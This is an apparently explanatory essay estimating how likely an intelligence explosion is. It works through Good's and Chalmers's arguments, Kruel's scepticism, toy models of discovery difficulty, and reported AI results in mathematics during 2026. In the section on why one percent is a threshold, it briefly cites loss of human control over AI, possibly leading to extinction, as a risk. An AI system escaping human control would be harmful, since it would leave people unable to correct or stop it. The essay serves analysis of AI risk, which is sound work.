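# How likely is an intelligence explosion? Estimating the probability of rapid recursive self-improvement

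## The one percent claim and the event it is about

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI. Each generation helps build a more capable successor in less time than the one before, so that years of progress happen within months or less. The statistician I. J. Good introduced the term in 1965. For decades, people discussed the idea mostly outside universities, in science fiction, popular books and internet forums. Its probability has become a practical question now that the leading AI companies aim to automate their own research and economists have started to model what would happen if they succeed.

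In November 2011, Alexander Kruel, who posted as XiXiDu on the forum LessWrong, took a sceptical view of the intelligence explosion in *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*. He granted that intelligence has real advantages over evolution in finding good designs, because a mind can pursue a goal, plan ahead, run experiments and copy what already works. But evolution produced altruism without foresight, and Kruel took this as evidence that intelligence is not many levels above it. He did not think the advantage was large enough to conclude that the probability of an intelligence explosion is "easily larger than 1%". His answer reflected a wider worry that each discovery might be so much harder to reach than the last that no gain in intelligence could make up the difference.

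Kruel claimed only that no one had good grounds for putting the probability comfortably above one percent, which is weaker than claiming that it is below one percent. He added that a definite answer would require knowing how much of any great leap in intelligence depends on lucky discovery. He also gave no date and no exact definition of the event, and both omissions matter a good deal.

Many of Kruel's readers supported the Singularity Institute, a small charity that worked on the dangers of superhuman AI. In a March 2012 follow-up, *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, he listed premises that would all have to be true for the charity to be a good use of a donor's money, and concluded that it was probably a bad choice.

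### Good's argument and its missing step

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) sets out the reasoning that Kruel resisted. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. If it was itself the best machine that people could build, it could therefore design one better than itself. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that human intelligence would be left far behind.

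The definition implies only that the machine could design one better machine. An explosion also requires that better machine, and each of its successors, to make an improvement at least as large, which Good asserted without proving. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) isolated this assumption by rewriting the argument as a chain of systems, each building a successor that exceeds it by at least some fixed margin. The chain holds only if increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems, which he called the proportionality thesis. He considered this the most crucial assumption in the argument and the most promising one for an opponent to attack.

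In his example of how it could fail, a 10 percent gain in intelligence allows only a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, halving each time. Every machine is still smarter than its maker and the line never ends, but the total gain never exceeds about 21 percent above the starting point. Good's premises also allow a steady 10 percent gain per generation, which would double intelligence in eight generations and raise it more than a hundredfold in forty-nine.

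In the discussion under lukeprog's *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* (2011), a LessWrong commenter called antigonus made much the same point. Antigonus complained that people tend to conflate two claims, that smarter designers are better at building a machine of any given level and that they find it easier to build something smarter than themselves. An AI with an IQ of 180 may be far better than a human at building one with an IQ of 190, yet still take longer to do it than humans took to build the first AI. An intelligence explosion requires the second claim, but most of the intuitive support is for the first.

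Good's argument also doesn't specify how fast the improvements would come. Chalmers needed a separate premise to conclude that superintelligence would come soon after the first smarter-than-human machine. He assumed that such machines would run on hardware much faster than the brain, and even then he stipulated that "soon" could mean decades. A chain of improvements that took decades would fit Good's argument, but most people today would consider it ordinary technological progress.

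### How AI systems get better

Whether the missing step holds depends on what it takes to improve an AI system. These systems are neural networks, which are large collections of adjustable numbers. In training, a computer shows the network a great many examples or tasks and gradually adjusts the numbers so that the network's output improves. The largest training runs can last three months or more and occupy whole data centres. Researchers call the hardware and processing this takes "compute". They also need compute to run finished systems, which they call inference, and to try out ideas on experimental systems before committing to a big training run. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that in 2024 only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute went into the final training of models, while the rest went into experiments.

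A developer who wants a more capable system can buy more compute or use existing compute better. Algorithmic efficiency measures the second by how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate it with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. By 2026, better methods had cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's accuracy at predicting text by a factor of about 700.

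AI R&D is the research and engineering that produces AI systems, from designing chips and writing training code to choosing which experiment to run next. People did nearly all of it until recently. It will be fully automated when AI systems can do every part of it at least as well as people, at no greater cost. AI systems could then develop better AI systems, which is the loop Good had in mind. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a single leading developer's present compute could then run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, assuming that such systems cost about as much to run as today's. The leading companies employ thousands. The paper focuses mostly on software because the loop runs faster there. A company can use an improved system for research almost at once, whereas better chips require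 factories that take years to build.

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help build better AI systems. It is already happening in a modest sense, and it need not lead to an explosion, because the rate of progress could rise somewhat and then level off.

### Three definitions, three probabilities

Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration in which advances that would otherwise take years happen in months or less. It does not have to last for any particular length of time, and they concede that nobody has yet worked out exactly how to measure the acceleration.

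Cunningham and colleagues work mainly with a different event, self-sustaining acceleration, which occurs when AI systems are enough to speed up AI progress without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. The definition sets no minimum speed. If algorithmic efficiency went from tripling every year to quadrupling every year over a decade, with nothing else growing, that would count, though few people would notice an explosion. They reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for the far stricter case in which AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time.

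The philosopher Toby Ord describes a growth pattern that shows how much these events differ. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he imagines a measure of intelligence that grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next, 30 percent in the month after, and so on. Ten percent a month is close to the tripling per year that Cunningham and colleagues estimate for current algorithmic progress, so the pattern can be read as starting from roughly today's pace. After twelve months the measure would have risen about 310-fold, which would take a little over five years at a steady tripling. In the twentieth month it would triple, making as much progress in a month as it does now in a year. This is an explosion by the standard of Chan and colleagues. It is also self-sustaining acceleration if staff and hardware stayed constant throughout. But the measure remains finite at every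 date, so the pattern is not an explosion under the strictest definition.

It follows that a person with one consistent view of the future should give three different numbers. Self-sustaining acceleration gets the highest, at least where software alone drives the process, because Chan and colleagues regard it as necessary for an explosion of that sort in their own sense. Infinity in finite time gets the lowest. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes it will actually happen; researchers who use such models generally expect them to stop matching reality before the fatal date. (The probability is not quite zero, for an odd reason. Some measures can reach infinity without anything remarkable taking place. A system that stops making mistakes on some set of tasks has an infinite mean time between failures, and all that has happened is that its accuracy has reached 100 percent.)

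Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy. Narrow capabilities could take off while broad ones lagged, perhaps for lack of data. Someone who counts that as an explosion will again report a higher probability than someone who does not.

Loose wording can spoil a survey in the same way. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) defined an intelligence explosion to participants as a process in which AI systems build improved successors, doing so "faster and better than the last time", so that their capabilities grow exponentially. Exponential growth means growth at a constant percentage rate, and algorithmic efficiency has grown roughly like that for years. A researcher who focused on "exponential" would have been judging a different event from one who focused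 on "faster".

Kruel seems to have had a narrower target than Chan and colleagues. He asked for evidence of a principle that would let people grow superhuman intelligence "overnight", and he pictured a lone program that would have to acquire its computing resources from scratch, for instance by buying shares in chip makers. In the scenario researchers discuss in 2026, a company fills data centres it already owns with automated researchers, and the process takes months. One could consistently assign a probability near one percent to the overnight version and a much higher one to the slower version.

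### Given full automation, or by a certain date

A probability of an explosion also needs a condition or a deadline. The conditional probability supposes that full automation has happened and asks how likely an explosion is then. The overall probability sets a date and supposes nothing. If an explosion requires full automation, the two are connected by a simple product:

P(explosion by a date) = P(full automation by that date) × P(explosion by that date, given full automation by then)

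If the probability of an intelligence explosion given full automation is 20 percent, a figure used here only for illustration, then a 5 percent chance of full automation by the chosen date gives an overall probability of one percent, and an 80 percent chance gives 16 percent. Both cases assume the same returns to intelligence. This calculation leaves out explosions that begin before the last research task is automated, so its result may be slightly too low.

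Kruel's reasoning bears mainly on the conditional probability, since it concerns what an intelligent machine could achieve by working on itself. If his one percent is read as an overall probability, it is easier to defend over a short period than over a long one. Chalmers, writing a year earlier, said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades but gave it a better than even chance before 2100. Anyone who shared that view and treated human-level AI as roughly equivalent to full automation would have to put the conditional probability under two percent to keep the overall figure for 2100 under one percent.

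The first term has changed a lot since then. Chan and colleagues argue that people should take seriously the possibility of even full automation of AI R&D within a few years. As the first term approaches 1, the overall probability approaches the conditional probability, so a sceptic can no longer reach a low estimate just by doubting that the machines will be built.

The physicist Michael Nielsen had applied the same arithmetic at around the time of Kruel's post. In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, he suggested that a reasonable person could put the probability of human-level AI within a century anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, and could use the same range for the probability that such machines would then rapidly and repeatedly increase their own intelligence. He thought anything more extreme would claim an understanding of minds and machines that nobody had. Multiplying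 the two lowest values gives one percent, so Kruel's threshold is the estimate of someone who is as doubtful about both steps as Nielsen considers reasonable. The ranges are Nielsen's judgement rather than measurements, so this does not refute Kruel, but it does show how much doubt a one percent estimate requires.

The overall probability also depends on whether people deliberately halt the process. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI could become able to do all the research while companies still employed people to do it, because of regulation or slow adoption. Chalmers called such cases "defeaters", along with disasters and active prevention, and argued only about what would happen without them, but an overall probability has to include them. If governments banned the last stages of automation, that probability would fall without changing the strength of Good's argument.

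### Why one percent is a threshold

The difference between a half percent chance and a two percent chance matters more here than for most predictions because the stakes are so large. Chan and colleagues list medical cures arriving years or decades early among the possible benefits. Among the dangers, they list a loss of human control over AI, which at the extreme could mean extinction, and a collapse of the checks that keep states and companies from seizing power. Chalmers concluded that even a small chance of an intelligence explosion makes it worth thinking about how to influence the outcome. Suppose, again for illustration, that an explosion has a one percent chance of happening and that one explosion in ten would kill everybody. The chance of losing some eight billion people would then be one in a thousand, which is an expected loss of eight million lives.

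Kruel distrusted this kind of multiplication. A commenter under lukeprog's page quoted Kruel's blog, where he declined to base his decisions on vast stakes at low probability and said he would keep giving far more weight to empirical evidence. The commenter compared the case for working on AI risk to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises an astronomically large reward in return. If the reward is large enough, the expected value favours handing over the wallet, however absurd the story. Most people conclude that something is wrong with the calculation.

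The objection is strong against tiny, made-up probabilities but much weaker at one percent. Households reasonably insure against fires that are less likely than that in any given year. Even Nielsen's most pessimistic figure for the whole sequence, including a transformation of the world at the end, was 0.2 percent, which he described as edging into the realm of serious possibility. So even if every step in Kruel's argument were sound, doubt about whether the probability is easily above one percent would not establish the "low priority" of his title. He would need to show that the probability is nearer to one in a million or that other dangers are both larger and easier to reduce, or give some reason to think that preparation is useless.

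## The argument that new discoveries grow harder faster than intelligence grows

Kruel's doubt rests on unknown unknowns, by which he mostly meant discoveries, but also obstacles, that nobody has yet thought of. *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* compares intelligence to a searchlight. A brighter light reaches further, but the next discovery may lie much further away than the last. An intelligence explosion would require the light's reach to grow much faster than the distance between discoveries, and Kruel thought it unreasonable to assume that it would.

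He suspected that each gain in intelligence takes more computation and time than the last. If these requirements grow steeply enough, even a perfectly rational machine might stop improving its mind and instead acquire better sensors or pursue its existing goal.

Kruel also thought that intelligence loses most of its advantage over evolution when the goal is to find something truly new. A mind can plan improvements within the ideas it already has, but it has to stumble on what it doesn't know exists, as evolution does. On this account, even Einstein owed his insights to good timing, because earlier discoveries had made them possible. Kruel wondered whether the noisiness of the human brain helps, since a distracted mind sometimes wanders into a discovery. He thought that dramatic improvements in intelligence depend on such discoveries more than anything else does.

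Learning a skill also requires feedback from the world outside the machine, and that feedback often comes slowly. Kruel imagined a computer copy of an adult human mind that wanted to become a pick-up artist with only an internet connection. However fast it thought, it would have to wait for people to respond, and it would depend on people to manufacture its hardware.

### A toy model of the searchlight

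The searchlight claim compares two rates of growth, so a little arithmetic makes it exact. Suppose that each discovery makes the next one s times harder to find and also makes the AI q times faster at searching. The wait for a discovery is its difficulty divided by the speed of the search, which means that each wait is s/q times as long as the one before. If the first wait is W and q is larger than s, all the waits together add up to

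W + W(s/q) + W(s/q)² + … = W / (1 − s/q)

With a first wait of 12 months, s = 1.2 and q = 1.5, each wait is 20 percent shorter than the last: 12 months, then 9.6, then about 7.7. The infinite series of waits adds up to 60 months, 48 of them after the first discovery. The tenth discovery arrives after about four and a half years, and by then the AI searches 58 times as fast as it did at the start. If instead s = 1.5 and q = 1.2, each wait is 25 percent longer than the last. The tenth discovery then arrives after 33 years, with the AI searching only six times as fast as at the start.

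The fast version of the model must stop being accurate before the 60 months end, but only the early part of the series has to hold for an explosion to occur.

Kruel was half right to require that the light reach "much farther" each time. Progress accelerates whenever q exceeds s, but it accelerates quickly only if q exceeds s by a wide margin. If s stays at 1.2 and q is 1.21, the waits still shrink, but they add up to 121 years. If q equals s, so that ideas become harder to find at exactly the rate at which the searcher improves, a discovery still arrives every 12 months forever and the AI's search speed grows exponentially.

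There is good evidence that s is above 1. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. People catch the easily fooled fish near the surface first, so the remaining fish are shrewder and deeper. He cites drug research, where the number of new drugs US regulators approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell from more than forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. He also cites Moore's law, the doubling of computer hardware's capacity about every two years. The productivity of the research behind it fell by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014, and chip makers kept up the pace only by spending vastly more on research.

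We can learn little about q from these figures, though. Forty-three years of Moore's law is about 21 doublings, so an eighteenfold rise in difficulty means that each doubling was roughly 14 percent harder than the one before. If every doubling had also made the same researchers 20 percent faster, the time between doublings would have shrunk without any new hiring. The drug figures are even less informative, because a new blood pressure pill doesn't make chemists more intelligent. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) applies this point to all of history. Farming, science and computers all led to further discoveries, but people could never use them to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could do the equivalent.

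Thorstad's argument is stronger when he asks for positive evidence that growth would continue. The event he doubts is also very demanding, since it requires machines to exceed people by as much as people exceed mice. His fishing pond analogy gives a reason to expect each catch to take longer if the angler never improves. Whether a self-improving angler would catch fish faster or slower depends on the ratio between how fast the angler improves and how fast the fish become harder to catch. Economists express this ratio as r, the returns to research effort.

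Intuition isn't much help in estimating the ratio. A forum post from 2014 or earlier, *The first AI probably won't be very smart*, says that self-improvement is unlike compound interest, because an AI that has one good idea today may not have another tomorrow. Its author thought it very unlikely that the AI would get smarter as fast as further improvement got harder. The point about compound interest is fair, but it only shows that q could be smaller than s.

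### Luck and trial and error

Luck alone doesn't change these results much. Suppose every unit of search has the same small chance of success, so that each wait is random and the numbers above are only averages. In the fast version of the model, the whole series still takes 60 months on average, with a standard deviation of 20 months. The finish date becomes uncertain, but the waits still get shorter on average. Luck supports Kruel's conclusion only if a better mind has no better luck than a worse one, which would keep q close to 1.

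A commenter under Kruel's post argued that progress would continue even then, because more speed might be enough without new insight. Evolution produced intelligence by trial and error, the commenter reasoned, and a computer could do that faster. This is a good reply in principle, but the number of trials is a problem. Yudkowsky cites an estimate that natural selection went through between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ organisms before producing humans. The true requirement could be far higher, since only planets where the search succeeded have observers to make the estimate. Genetic algorithms, programs that imitate mutation and selection, can design a decent radio antenna, but Yudkowsky judged that on the computers of 2013 they were nowhere near designing a spider's brain.

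He expected the process to start somewhere between blind search and human engineering. An AI could examine far fewer designs than evolution did because it would choose them better, and far more than human engineers can because it would work faster. It could also use its own intelligence to choose the next improvements, whereas natural selection did not use the intelligence of *Homo erectus* to pick the next mutations. In the toy model's terms, evolution ran with q close to 1 for billions of years and still produced human beings.

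Yudkowsky also took human ancestry as evidence about s. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from the earlier *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains don't seem to have become exponentially harder to evolve. He rightly called this version of the argument incredibly oversimplified. Evolution does not maximise intelligence, and nobody has a scale for comparing the two steps.

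Kruel conceded that intelligence can jump fitness gaps, which is in tension with his claim about luck. Evolution can rarely pass through a design that works worse than the current one, because organisms with the worse design tend to leave fewer descendants. It is therefore very unlikely to reach a design on the far side of such a gap, however long it runs. An engineer can take a working machine apart, spend months with nothing working, and end up with something better. The engineer may still need luck to think of the new design, but has much better odds than evolution does.

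Another of Kruel's readers pointed out that innovation clusters where there are more scientists, where they are more intelligent, and where they have more time and better connections. If discovery were mostly random, it would not follow talent so closely. Some of the correlation surely runs the other way, since able people move to fields where discoveries are already coming quickly, but it is hard to believe that all of it does. A more sceptical commenter replied that some universities now employ more scientists than they did at any point in the nineteenth century, yet ideas as big as evolution or Maxwell's equations do not keep arriving. This objection is again about s, and both commenters can be right.

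Slow feedback instead sets a minimum time between discoveries. Suppose that every discovery in the fast version also requires two months of experiments that no amount of intelligence can shorten. The first wait becomes 14 months and later ones shrink towards two months, so progress still becomes almost seven times faster. If the experiments took two years each, progress would barely accelerate. Kruel's example of the emulated pick-up artist is therefore persuasive about social skills but has little bearing on research that mostly happens inside a computer, where the delay depends on how long it takes to train and test a system.

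### Flight, altruism and chess

To support his view that intelligence is not far ahead of evolution, Kruel pointed out that aircraft are still less manoeuvrable and less energy-efficient than birds and insects. He admitted that the cargo version of the Boeing 747 can take off at almost twice its empty weight, while a harpy eagle can lift only about three-quarters of its own weight. But an eagle can snatch its load from a mountainside, and he concluded that artificial flight had never been strongly superior to natural flight.

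Several commenters noticed that the comparison is unfair to engineers. When an object doubles in length and keeps its shape, its weight rises eightfold but the cross-section of its supports rises only fourfold, so large things are weaker for their weight than small ones. An ant scaled up a thousand times could not support its own weight, let alone carry twenty times as much. It is impressive that something as large as a 747 flies at all. Yudkowsky gives examples where engineering wins: the wheel beats the cheetah, and the Saturn V moon rocket beats the falcon. Engineers took a tiny fraction of the time that evolution had. They often win by a huge margin on the one quality they are trying to improve and lose on others they care about less. An AI that designs AI systems would need to beat brains only at research, and could be useless at most other things brains do well.

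Altruism is an even weaker example. Kruel said that it works above the level of the individual and even of society, and that human ingenuity had not matched it. One commenter could not understand what this meant. Others gave explanations that need no ingenuity. A gene that makes an animal help its relatives can spread because the relatives often carry the same gene. Much of the rest of human kindness benefits the person who shows it, and some may come from manipulation by others or from an instinct to help family that is misapplied to outsiders.

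The same kind of evidence also supports the opposite conclusion. If a process without foresight can produce altruism or a human mind, designing such things may take less cleverness than it seems to. Yudkowsky argues that natural selection puts a strong upper limit on how sophisticated a designer must be to produce human-level intelligence. This limit applies only to sophistication, though, and natural selection took an enormous amount of effort.

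Chess provides a cleaner test because Kruel asked about something that had not yet happened. He wanted to know why no learning algorithm had taught itself to play from the rules alone. Six years later, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) described AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that had done so. AlphaZero begins by playing at random. A neural network takes a position, gives each possible move a probability and estimates who will win. A search procedure uses those outputs to explore continuations and choose a move. Training then adjusts the network to better predict the moves the search favoured and the results of the games. The better network improves the search, which gives the network better examples to learn from.

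AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the 2016 world champion program, after four hours of training. It later played a hundred games against Stockfish without losing, although it examined only 80,000 positions a second while Stockfish examined 70 million. In Kruel's terms, AlphaZero had a brighter searchlight rather than a faster one. It had also found the popular human openings on its own.

Kruel's question was already slightly out of date when he asked it. Silver and colleagues mention Meep, a 2009 program that started with random weights, learned by playing against itself, and beat human international masters in 13 of 15 games. However, people had designed the features it used to evaluate positions, so it started with somewhat more than the rules.

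AlphaZero's success removes one of Kruel's examples but doesn't settle the main argument. The program had the exact rules and could play 44 million games against itself, using 5,000 specialised chips to generate them. Little research offers such nearly ideal feedback. A network that has learned chess also cannot play Go well, as *Learning to Play* (2026) notes, so DeepMind trained a separate one for each game. Most importantly, AlphaZero got better at chess, not at designing learning algorithms. People wrote its algorithm, which stayed the same throughout. Still, its success shows that it is risky to treat "nobody has done this yet" as evidence of a deep obstacle.

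### Unknown unknowns as opportunities

Kruel anticipated the objection that an AI without advanced nanotechnology might use something people had not thought of, and he replied, "But what, magic?" Yudkowsky takes up this possibility in a section on returns to unknown unknowns, which he is willing to call "returns on magic". He argues that people today can do things that would have looked like magic in the eleventh century, and that a thousand years is not very long. He adds that chimpanzees cannot comprehend humans, although the two species have similarly structured brains. He concludes that people should assign significant probability to greater speed or better brain algorithms producing capabilities that nobody can now foresee.

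His main argument is that an intelligent agent looks for the useful surprises and ignores the rest. New facts about the world can be good or bad news, and the speed-of-light limit would have been bad news for nineteenth-century engineers. But an agent doesn't have to act on every possibility it discovers. Physics might permit a financial contract that costs a penny and can lose a quadrillion dollars, and a superintelligence would not buy it. Unknown unknowns therefore widen the range of possible returns, and the agent can choose from the better ones.

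Suppose, for example, that a familiar method would improve an AI by 10 percent, and an untried one is equally likely to improve it by 30 percent or make it 10 percent worse. Both have an expected gain of 10 percent. An agent that can test the new method and fall back on the familiar one if it fails gets 30 percent half the time and 10 percent otherwise, so the uncertainty doubles its expected gain to 20 percent.

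But the agent has to find the untried method first, and testing it has to take few resources. Yudkowsky's argument is about what discoveries are worth once an agent can choose among them, whereas Kruel's is about how long they take to find. An agent also can't avoid every bad surprise. It can refuse a terrible contract, but if every route to a better AI turns out to need some scarce ingredient, it has no better route. Unknown unknowns could make q or s larger than anyone expects.

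Yudkowsky was uneasy about the argument himself because it seems impossible to defeat, and he recognised that an argument nobody could defeat in any possible world is insensitive to what the world is like. He did not know how people could discover that there were no such returns if in fact there were none. He did find some reason to doubt that any future discovery will permit faster-than-light travel, since its possibility would make the absence of alien visitors even harder to explain. He insisted that his case for an intelligence explosion should stand without unknown unknowns. That seems right, and it applies to Kruel's side as well, because a sceptic who relies on undiscovered obstacles has an argument that is just as hard to defeat.

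### Limits from computational complexity

One of Kruel's commenters gave a more technical reason to expect each step to be harder than the last. Computational complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. For some problems, every known exact method takes exponentially more work in the worst case. If the work doubles with each extra item, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, belongs to a family of problems for which most computer scientists believe no fast general method exists, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP. The commenter observed that circuit design and memory management both involve problems from this family, so an AI that tried to improve its own hardware and software might soon run into diminishing returns.

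In a January 2018 blog post, Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, connected this to the record of computer chess. Computing power and algorithms had improved exponentially for more than thirty years, while the ratings of the best programs had risen roughly linearly. If designing machines is similar, the rate of improvement might be proportional only to the logarithm of intelligence. A machine with a million units of intelligence would then improve just twice as fast as one with a thousand. Over a time T, intelligence would grow roughly in proportion to T log T, which is barely faster than linear growth.

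The straight line depends on the scale, however. In chess ratings, a 100-point lead gives a player an expected score of 64 percent, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds by about 1.8. A program whose rating rises steadily therefore improves its odds against a fixed opponent exponentially. Neither scale measures what matters for machine design, which is how much sooner a better designer finds the next improvement. The chess record doesn't contain that information, and according to the post itself, nobody can know for sure whether the analogy holds.

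The writer Ramez Naam made a numerical version of a similar objection, which the essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* describes and disputes. In one version, a designer with an intelligence of 1 can build a mind with an intelligence of 2, but difficulty rises with the square of the level. The mind of 2 then builds one of about 2.8, which builds one of 3.4, and later minds never get past 4. *Complexity no Bar to AI* replies that this gives every generation the same fixed amount of computation. If an AI can keep working for longer, the ceiling disappears. Doubling its intelligence makes the next doubling four times as hard and the AI twice as fast, so in the toy model s is 4 and q is 2, and each doubling takes twice as long as the last. If the AI also gets twice as much hardware each time, every doubling takes the same time. Naam's assumption about s rules out an explosion from software alone, but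 complexity theory doesn't tell us whether that assumption is true.

The formal results also allow much practical progress, because they usually concern exact answers in the worst case, while an engineer needs only a good answer to the case at hand. Programs have found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that is within 0.05 percent of the shortest possible. Naam's own examples of exponential difficulty included some forms of protein folding, and DeepMind has since released predicted structures for about 200 million proteins without solving the general problem exactly, which biologists did not need. The essay also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who notes that if P ≠ NP limits computers, it plausibly limits human brains too. A machine under the same limit could still overtake people by using better rules of thumb.

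These replies work best against the claim that complexity will keep AI weak. They do less to show that progress would accelerate, which, as antigonus pointed out, is a separate claim. The commenter who raised the objection questioned only the acceleration and called the objection a reason to do more research. The same commenter listed most of the loopholes without prompting and warned that people are biased towards thinking their own field is the relevant one.

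## Estimating how often unforeseen discoveries arrive

Kruel expected undiscovered obstacles and Yudkowsky expected undiscovered opportunities. Neither could list them, but statisticians can still gauge how common they are by using a record of past discoveries to estimate the chance that the next one will be of an unfamiliar kind.

### Counting the kinds seen once

The standard method comes from I. J. Good, who published it twelve years before he wrote about an intelligence explosion. Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, imagines a collector who catches N animals at random from a population of many species. If n₁ of the species turn up exactly once, then

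chance that the next animal belongs to a new species ≈ n₁ / N

Good credited Alan Turing with the formula behind this result. Both were codebreakers during the Second World War, and IMAGINARY's *The Enigma behind the Good–Turing formula* traces the discovery to those years.

We can see why the formula works by checking, for each animal in the collection, whether any of the others belongs to its species. Only the n₁ animals whose species turned up once have no match, and each of them would have been a surprise to a collector who had already caught all the rest. The next animal is in almost the same position, so its chance of being a surprise is about n₁ in N.

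Suppose an AI company has logged 100 improvements to its training methods and sorted them into kinds, such as better data filtering or arithmetic with fewer digits. If 8 of the kinds appear only once, the chance that the next improvement will be of a new kind is about 8/100, or 8 percent. At that rate, the chance of at least one new kind among the next ten improvements is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57 percent. These figures are rough, since luck could easily move the count of eight by three either way. Good warned that his results are less reliable when n₁, the number of kinds seen only once, is small.

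The estimate also depends on how finely the company categorizes the improvements in its log. It is 100 percent if the company treats every improvement as unique, because all 100 kinds then appear once, and zero if it files them all under "better software". The estimate is useful only if the company chooses sensible categories before looking at the counts.

### Size, speed and a change of searcher

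The formula doesn't account for how much each discovery matters. The eight one-off kinds might each have saved one percent of the company's compute, while a ninth could save half of it. Averaging past savings wouldn't help much, because very large discoveries are rare and a log of 100 improvements may not contain any.

It also gives a chance per improvement rather than per month. A company that makes 10 improvements a month should expect a new kind of improvement about every five weeks. If automated researchers made 100 a month, new kinds would at first arrive nearly ten times as often, then less often as the company used up the kinds within its reach. Statisticians have extended the method to predict what a larger sample would contain, but the predictions generally become very unreliable once that sample is more than twice the size of the original.

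The method's most serious problem is that it assumes random draws from one unchanging population. Someone who catches butterflies by day can't use those counts to estimate how many kinds of moth fly at night. Similarly, a log of discoveries by human researchers may be a poor guide to what a different kind of researcher, such as an AI, would find.

One example is matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the computation in neural networks. Matrices are rectangular tables of numbers, and for large n, the number of steps needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows as n raised to some exponent. The schoolbook method has an exponent of 3, and by 2010 mathematicians had proved that 2.3737 was possible. Six further improvements brought it down to 2.3713 by 2024. *Q*, an August 2026 survey of discovery rates by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, noted that every improvement had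 been a human proof and found no sign of acceleration. Less than two months later, an OpenAI model proved that 2.25 was possible, an improvement about fifty times as large as the previous six combined.

Early in 2026, Scientific American described AI as "nowhere near" able to solve major open problems in mathematics. That was a reasonable summary of the record at the time, but it was out of date within months.

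### What AI discovered in mathematics

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture. In 1946 Erdős had proposed a limit on how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and the model found arrangements that exceed it. The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026) cites OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck as saying that a general model produced the solution with no special mathematical tuning and no human input.

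By July, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the company's model Claude Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture says that if a map defined by polynomials stretches volumes by the same non-zero factor everywhere, another polynomial map can undo it. The counterexample shows that this fails in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. This counts against Kruel's view that a mind can only find something truly new by stumbling on it.

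In early October, OpenAI published the proof that an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, is achievable for matrix multiplication. In *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, Pass (2026) then gave an explicit method that reaches the same bound. The basic trick recovers the results of c + 2 polynomial multiplications from c multiplications. It arranges the inputs so that most intermediate terms cancel, then fits an extra product into the gap they leave. Repeating the trick in many variables compounds the saving, and the exponent approaches 9/4 as c grows.

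In November, OpenAI released a proof that no method of matrix multiplication can have an exponent below 9/4. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that many researchers had expected the true exponent to be 2. The same model therefore found both a large opportunity and an obstacle that few people had expected.

The model also found something nobody had asked for, which is close to a literal unknown unknown. On the way to the November result, it proved that the work needed to check a list for duplicates using circuits of simple logic gates grows faster than the length of the list. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that earlier bounds for problems of this kind had only been proportional to the length, and that two outside mathematicians noticed the new result before anyone at OpenAI did.

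### How common these discoveries are

A few famous successes aren't enough to estimate a rate. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. That pace is sixteen times the previous record of four in a full year. The resolved problems include the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous in mathematics, which Alpöge proved in November with internal Claude models.

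Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. The rest were mostly proofs. This suggests that AI is not mainly good at finding counterexamples, even though a computer can try huge numbers of cases.

OpenAI's October release is useful because it includes the number of problems attempted. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company posed about 4,000 open problems to its model and published results on 372 of them, 78 of which were counterexamples. The success rate was about 9 percent, or 6 percent if only full solutions count. A typical result used about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro compute, which the paper very roughly estimates cost $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the cost per result including failures was about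 eleven times higher, which is still cheap for an open problem.

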